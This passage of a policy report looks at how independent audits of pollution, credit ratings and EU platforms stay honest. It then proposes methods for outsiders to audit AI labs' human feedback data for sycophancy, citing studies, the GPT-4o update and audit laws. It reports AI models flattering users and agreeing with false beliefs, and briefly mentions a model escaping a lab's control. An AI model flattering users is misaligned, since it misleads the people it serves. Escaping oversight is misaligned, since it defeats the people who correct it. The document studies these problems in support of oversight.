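- An agency generally can't rate bonds at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year.
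- When an analyst leaves the agency, it may have to review whether a conflict of interest influenced the analyst's ratings, and correct any that it did.
- Agencies must publish their rating histories and statistics on how well their ratings performed.

Separating analysts from salespeople addresses the problem that Griffin and Tang found. But an issuer can still take its business elsewhere, and analysts can know that without talking to salespeople. The SEC's staff still regard ratings shopping as a concern, especially for private ratings, because outsiders can't scrutinise them.

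Enforcing the rules also depends on records. In September 2024, the SEC settled cases against six rating agencies, including S&P, Moody's and Fitch, for failing to keep electronic messages, some of which discussed rating decisions. An investigator would need those messages to find out why an agency changed a rating.

*Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, has concerns about shopping for private ratings. Since January 2026, American insurance regulators have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. They can compare the bond's yield with those of bonds that other agencies have given the same rating, which lets them check the rating against investors' view of the risk long before any default.

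### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union has chosen a system closer to Gujarat's old one for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each of them to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover duties such as handling users' complaints and reducing the service's risks to society. The first reports came out in late 2024.

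The Act includes some protections. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after it. An auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's old limit was three years, and most auditors' readings there were still unreliable. The Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work.

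For each duty, the auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 40 duties and an independent 95% chance of meeting each, an honest auditor would give it a negative overall opinion 87% of the time. Readers therefore need the separate conclusions, because a negative overall opinion isn't good evidence that the auditor was tough or that the platform behaved badly. They should also look for anything the auditor couldn't examine, which the auditor has to explain.

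Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a contact address. Others are much vaguer, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform creates. The Act doesn't define what level of risk would pass. The Commission's rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can record reservations about those benchmarks and still reach a positive conclusion, so a platform may pass an audit whose criteria it largely set.

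### What makes an audit truthful?

The systems differ in who chooses the auditor, who pays, who checks the work, and what an auditor loses by reporting falsely:

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the work | Cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | Loss of certificate, in theory |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges | Lower pay in the second year, and perhaps no more work |
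| Issuer-paid credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, after defaults, and regulators | Loss of reputation, and possible penalties |
| Digital Services Act audits | The platform | The platform | The Commission, if it investigates | Mainly loss of reputation |

Random assignment and central payment take away the auditor's reason to please the client. They don't require anyone to know the right answer, so a regulator could use them even for audits of something as vague as a platform's risks to society. But they don't give the auditor a reason to work hard.

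Back-checks and pay for accuracy give auditors a reason to report honestly, but both methods require a second measurement to compare with the first. Gujarat's colleges could take another water sample within days. In the second year, an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, more than a third of the average fee. However, the scoring formula averaged errors across pollutants, so an auditor who reported one too high and another too low could appear accurate.

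Bond ratings are harder to check because defaults are rare and may come years later, when the people who rated the bonds may have already collected their bonuses and left. If honestly rated bonds in some category defaulted 0.5% of the time and inflated ones 1.5% of the time, an investigator would need about 1,550 bonds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When nothing can be measured directly, a regulator can have a second auditor repeat the work without seeing the first one's conclusions. Large disagreements would show that at least one of them was unreliable. Agreement would be weaker evidence of reliability, since both might rely on the same benchmarks from the platform. Paying auditors to agree would weaken that evidence further, because each would have a reason to write whatever the other was likely to write, like an annotator who earns more by guessing the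 majority's choice.

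## What could an outside audit of AI feedback data detect?

Gujarat's colleges exposed inaccurate audits by taking a second water sample. An auditor of AI feedback could do something similar by asking new raters to judge the same answers again. That would test the labels, but a lab can also shift a chatbot's behaviour through its instructions to raters, its filters, its weights and its launch decisions. An auditor would therefore need five kinds of record:

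| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparisons and ratings, including discarded ones | Raters who favour agreeable, long or confident answers; spam | How much the labels affected the model |
| Instructions to raters | Rules that reward warmth or play down mistakes | Whether raters followed them; biases nobody wrote down |
| Filtering rules | Filters that remove one kind of verdict more than another | Biases in the labels before filtering |
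| Weights of the reward signals | User approval outweighing accuracy | Errors inside each signal |
| Measures used in launch decisions | A missing test; usage figures overriding testers | Unrecorded reasons for a launch |

An auditor who sees only some of the feedback records can blame the wrong cause. Suppose raters favour the more agreeable answer in 500 comparisons and the less agreeable one in another 500. A filter meant to catch careless work then drops 50 of the labels that favoured agreement and 150 of those that didn't. The lab trains on the remaining 800 labels, 56% of which favour agreement. An auditor who received only those 800 would blame the raters for a lean that the filter caused.

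Weights can also mislead an auditor. Suppose accuracy carries 80% of the weight and user approval 20%, but accuracy scores run from 0 to 1 and approval scores from 0 to 10. Approval can then move the total by up to 2 points, and accuracy by only 0.8. The auditor therefore needs to know both the weight of each signal and how much it varies.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lab's labels favour agreeable answers. The lab numbers every comparison it collected, including those it discarded, and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a record. The auditor then picks numbers at random and asks for those comparisons, so the lab can't choose the sample or alter it afterwards without being detected.

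The auditor keeps the pairs in which one answer agrees more with what the user seems to believe. Three new raters, recruited by neither the lab nor its data company, judge each pair without seeing the original label, and the majority decides.

To test whether the original raters favored agreement, the auditor should look at the pairs where the new raters disagree with the original label. If the original raters had no such bias, they should have chosen the agreeable answer in about half of these pairs. Counting how often they chose it across all pairs wouldn't be enough, because users are often right, and the agreeable answer is then often better.

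Mistakes that favor agreeable answers suggest a taste for flattery only if the auditor first balances the sample. Suppose the agreeable answer is worse in 70 pairs out of 100, and the original raters were careless and got 30% of all pairs wrong. They would wrongly choose the agreeable answer 21 times and wrongly reject it 9 times, so 70% of their mistakes would favor it even if they had no such taste. To balance the sample, the auditor can use as many pairs in which the new raters preferred the agreeable answer as pairs in which they preferred the other, so that careless mistakes roughly cancel out.

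If the original raters really chose the agreeable answer in a share $p$ of the disagreements, the number of disagreements the auditor needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, or a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real bias of that size. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 194 disagreements, and telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900. With 194, the auditor would report a bias towards agreement if the original raters had chosen the agreeable answer at least 111 times.

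The auditor has to re-label more pairs than that, because the two sets of raters will often agree. If they disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the smaller test needs about 780 pairs and the larger one about 19,600. At $5 a judgement and three judgements a pair, the labels would cost roughly $12,000 for the smaller test and $294,000 for the larger one.

Whether the larger test is worth the money depends on how much a bias in the labels affects the model. Suppose the original and new raters disagree on a quarter of the pairs, and the original raters chose the agreeable answer in 60% of those disagreements. If the new raters chose the agreeable answer 50% of the time overall, the original raters chose it 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with a training strength of β = 5, this gap would raise a model's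 agreement with false beliefs from 20% to 40%. A 52% share of the disagreements would raise it only to 23%. The smaller, cheaper test would therefore usually catch the more serious bias.

An audit that compares new raters' labels with the original ones would miss a bias that both groups share. If they enjoy flattery equally, for example, their labels will agree. The auditor should therefore include questions with checkable answers, where a user states something false, and give the new raters time and references to check it. Thumbs ratings need a slightly different test because a user rates a single answer. New raters could grade the same answers, and the auditor could see whether users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers that the new raters marked down.

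### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Re-labelling tests a suspicion the auditor already has. To look for problems they don't yet suspect, the auditor can use software that analyzes a preference dataset and describes which kinds of responses the data rewards.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gives a language model pairs of answers with the raters' choices and prompts it to propose rules that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The tool merges similar rules, checks how often each one predicts the raters' choices, and keeps those that predict best. The researchers first tested it on small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and it often recovered similar rules. An auditor could plant a bias in the same way to check whether the tool can find it.

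They then tested possible biases on about 13,000 human preferences. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers predicted 57.1% of the choices it applied to in data from Chatbot Arena, and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. Because the rule applied to nearly all the pairs in both datasets, these results are very unlikely to be luck. A rule favouring numbered lists predicted 62% of choices in the Arena data and 72% in PRISM, though it applied to fewer pairs.

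In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyze how the two answers in each pair differ. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and breaks the result down into 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, predicting the winning answer from these features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

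The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found in the Arena data was against refusals. An answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and many of the refused requests in the examples were toxic. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its score on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. An auditor could use the same experiment to show that a suspicious pattern in the labels affects what a model learns.

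Auditors still have to interpret the patterns they find. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. The raters mostly leaned to the centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. A reward model trained on those labels might still learn to penalise answers for emphasising sustainability where it is relevant.

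The tool from Movva and colleagues and the older Inverse Constitutional AI both find correlations, so neither can show why a rater chose an answer. They also miss some preferences. Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including a dislike of refusals that the older tool had missed.

Their own method is poorly suited to detecting an important kind of sycophancy, agreement with a user's false beliefs. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because their numerical summaries probably don't capture whether an answer is correct. The software also compares the two answers without the user's message, which makes it hard to tell whether either one agrees with the user. A clean result from this tool would therefore be weak evidence that a lab's labels don't reward this kind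 of sycophancy.

### Obstacles, and how far an auditor can get round them

Users' conversations can include medical or family details, and someone who clicked a thumbs-up didn't necessarily agree to let a stranger read the chat. An auditor could start with comparisons that use prompts written by paid annotators. For real conversations, Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which a language model analyses data inside protected hardware and releases only totals. The system adds a little random noise to hide what any one person contributed. At a common privacy setting, and with one record per person, the noise typically changes a count by only one or two, too little to hide a 60–40 split among 194 disagreements. But because human raters couldn't read the conversations, an AI judge would have to re-label them inside the hardware, and it might be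 biased toward agreeable answers too.

Labs also treat their preference data as a trade secret. A pilot in August 2026 showed how two parties can run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased safety questions. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that the model answered the questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, so Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides could approve the code beforehand, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

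The pilot tested a model's answers, not feedback data, but in principle an auditor could run a program on a lab's comparisons in the same kind of enclave, which would release only the results. The instructions to raters and the reward weights are short enough for a few auditors to read at the lab's office under a confidentiality agreement.

People also disagree about what a good answer is. Findeis and colleagues found one group of PRISM raters who seemed to prefer concise answers and another who often favoured more detail, and an auditor has no basis for calling either group wrong. The re-labelling test is therefore most convincing on checkable facts. On matters of taste, an auditor can report how the groups' preferences differ and whether the lab's labels match its stated goal. If a lab publicly tells its models not to flatter users, for example, the auditor can use that instruction as the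 standard and report that labels rewarding flattery conflict with it.

A dishonest lab could clean up its data before the auditor arrives. The fingerprint only protects against changes made after the lab creates it, so labs would ideally create one each week as the labels come in. An auditor could also compare the list with data companies' bills. If a lab paid for 1,000,000 labels but lists 940,000, the other 60,000 need an explanation. This wouldn't catch every deception, since a data company that depends on the lab might help hide the gap.

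The hardest problem is that the weight given to each feedback signal may matter more than the labels. A label audit before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have found genuine user ratings, perhaps with a modest lean towards agreeable answers. According to OpenAI, the trouble came from how those ratings combined with its other changes. To detect that, an auditor would have to train small models with the old and new weights and compare them, or test the finished model for sycophancy. Testing the finished model takes much less compute and no feedback data, but it wouldn't show what caused the sycophancy.

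### Who could demand an audit?

As of early December 2026, neither the main American AI laws nor the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires an outside audit of feedback data. There is no public record of such an audit at a leading lab.

The attorneys general who wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025 came closer than any other officials to asking for an outside audit of feedback data, but the outside audits they asked for were of models. They blamed sycophancy partly on giving too much influence to human feedback, including thumbs ratings. They wanted companies to train everyone who provides that feedback in the companies' sycophancy policies, report publicly on their datasets, and, whenever a model turned out to be sycophantic, publish what they had changed in its training data.

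Forty-two attorneys general signed the letter, which gave companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. The letter isn't a law, but the officials warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing laws.

Several of the letter's demands closely match a list that three former federal officials had published five weeks earlier through Georgetown Law (2025). That list also asked companies to audit their training data for "implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery" and publish the findings, a more direct request that the letter left out. Companies would do these audits themselves, so outsiders would still need a way to check them.

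State laws on the most advanced AI models deal mainly with catastrophes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. New York's act originally included an audit requirement but lost it during months of negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

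Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). They will check whether a lab follows its own framework for preventing mass casualties or major property damage, for example from weapons or from a model escaping the lab's control. Those harms do not include a chatbot giving millions of people slightly flattering advice, so the auditors would have reason to look at feedback data only if a lab's framework relied on it.

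California passed two further laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The laws could therefore apply to feedback data if California first passed a rule about it. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing.

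The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI relies partly on documents that companies give privately to the regulator. These can cover how a lab obtained and annotated its training data, which would help an investigator know what to ask for. The code also provides for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but evaluators can test a model without seeing the comparisons used to train it.

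AVERI's proposals go furthest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit, with more access at each:

| Level | Access to training data | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Subsets of the data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
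| 3 | The data itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | The data, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Training data presumably includes preference data, although the proposal's long list of useful records doesn't include rater instructions or reward weights. The proposal covers harms such as addiction to AI, so a level 2 auditor could reasonably ask for a sample of preference comparisons. But an auditor at that level assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't deceiving anyone. Letting the auditor draw the sample at random would remove part of that assumption with little extra effort.

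Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models, because companies choose reward weights and decide when to launch, and an auditor who only queries the finished model can't see those choices. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI, which he founded, as a research institute that will run pilots and help others do the auditing rather than become the industry's auditor itself.

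### Cheaper alternatives

A lab could publish the measures it uses to decide on a launch, along with the results and the name of whoever approved the launch. Such a list for the April update would have shown that OpenAI was counting users' approval and had no sycophancy test, and an outsider could have objected without seeing any conversations. However, labs would learn to do well on the published tests, and staff could also be swayed by an unlisted figure, such as the number of daily users.

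Another option is to separate the people who judge quality from those who benefit from higher usage. The attorneys general asked companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions and to tie leaders' performance reviews to safety as well as growth. Such a separation would cost little and would cover weights, labels and launches. But both groups would still work for the same company, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the separation was real. An auditor could check by looking at how staff earn bonuses and how often a safety objection has stopped a launch.

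Independent organisations can also collect their own feedback from users. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has representative groups compare chatbots without knowing which is which. VentureBeat reports that Gemini 3 Pro got a trust score of 69 in these tests, up from 16 for Gemini 2.5. Blind testing removes the effect of a famous brand, and the lab can't filter the results. But people may trust a model more because it is more reliable or because it is more pleasing, and Prolific sells human data, so it has commercial interests of its own. Asking people a month later how the advice had turned out would come closer to measuring whether it served their interests.

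Liability doesn't require anyone to see the data in advance. If a lab has to pay for the harm its chatbot causes, it has a reason to fix the labels, the weights or the launch process, whichever caused it. The attorneys general cited state laws on defective products, failure to warn and deceptive practices. However, courts are slow, and they deal best with severe harm to identifiable people. If flattery cost each of 100 million users $2 in bad decisions, the total would be $200 million, but few users would notice their loss, let alone be able to prove it.

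Brundage and colleagues point out that liability could also encourage audits, because a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court. Labs would then have a reason to pay for audits before any law requires them, but also to look for a lenient auditor.
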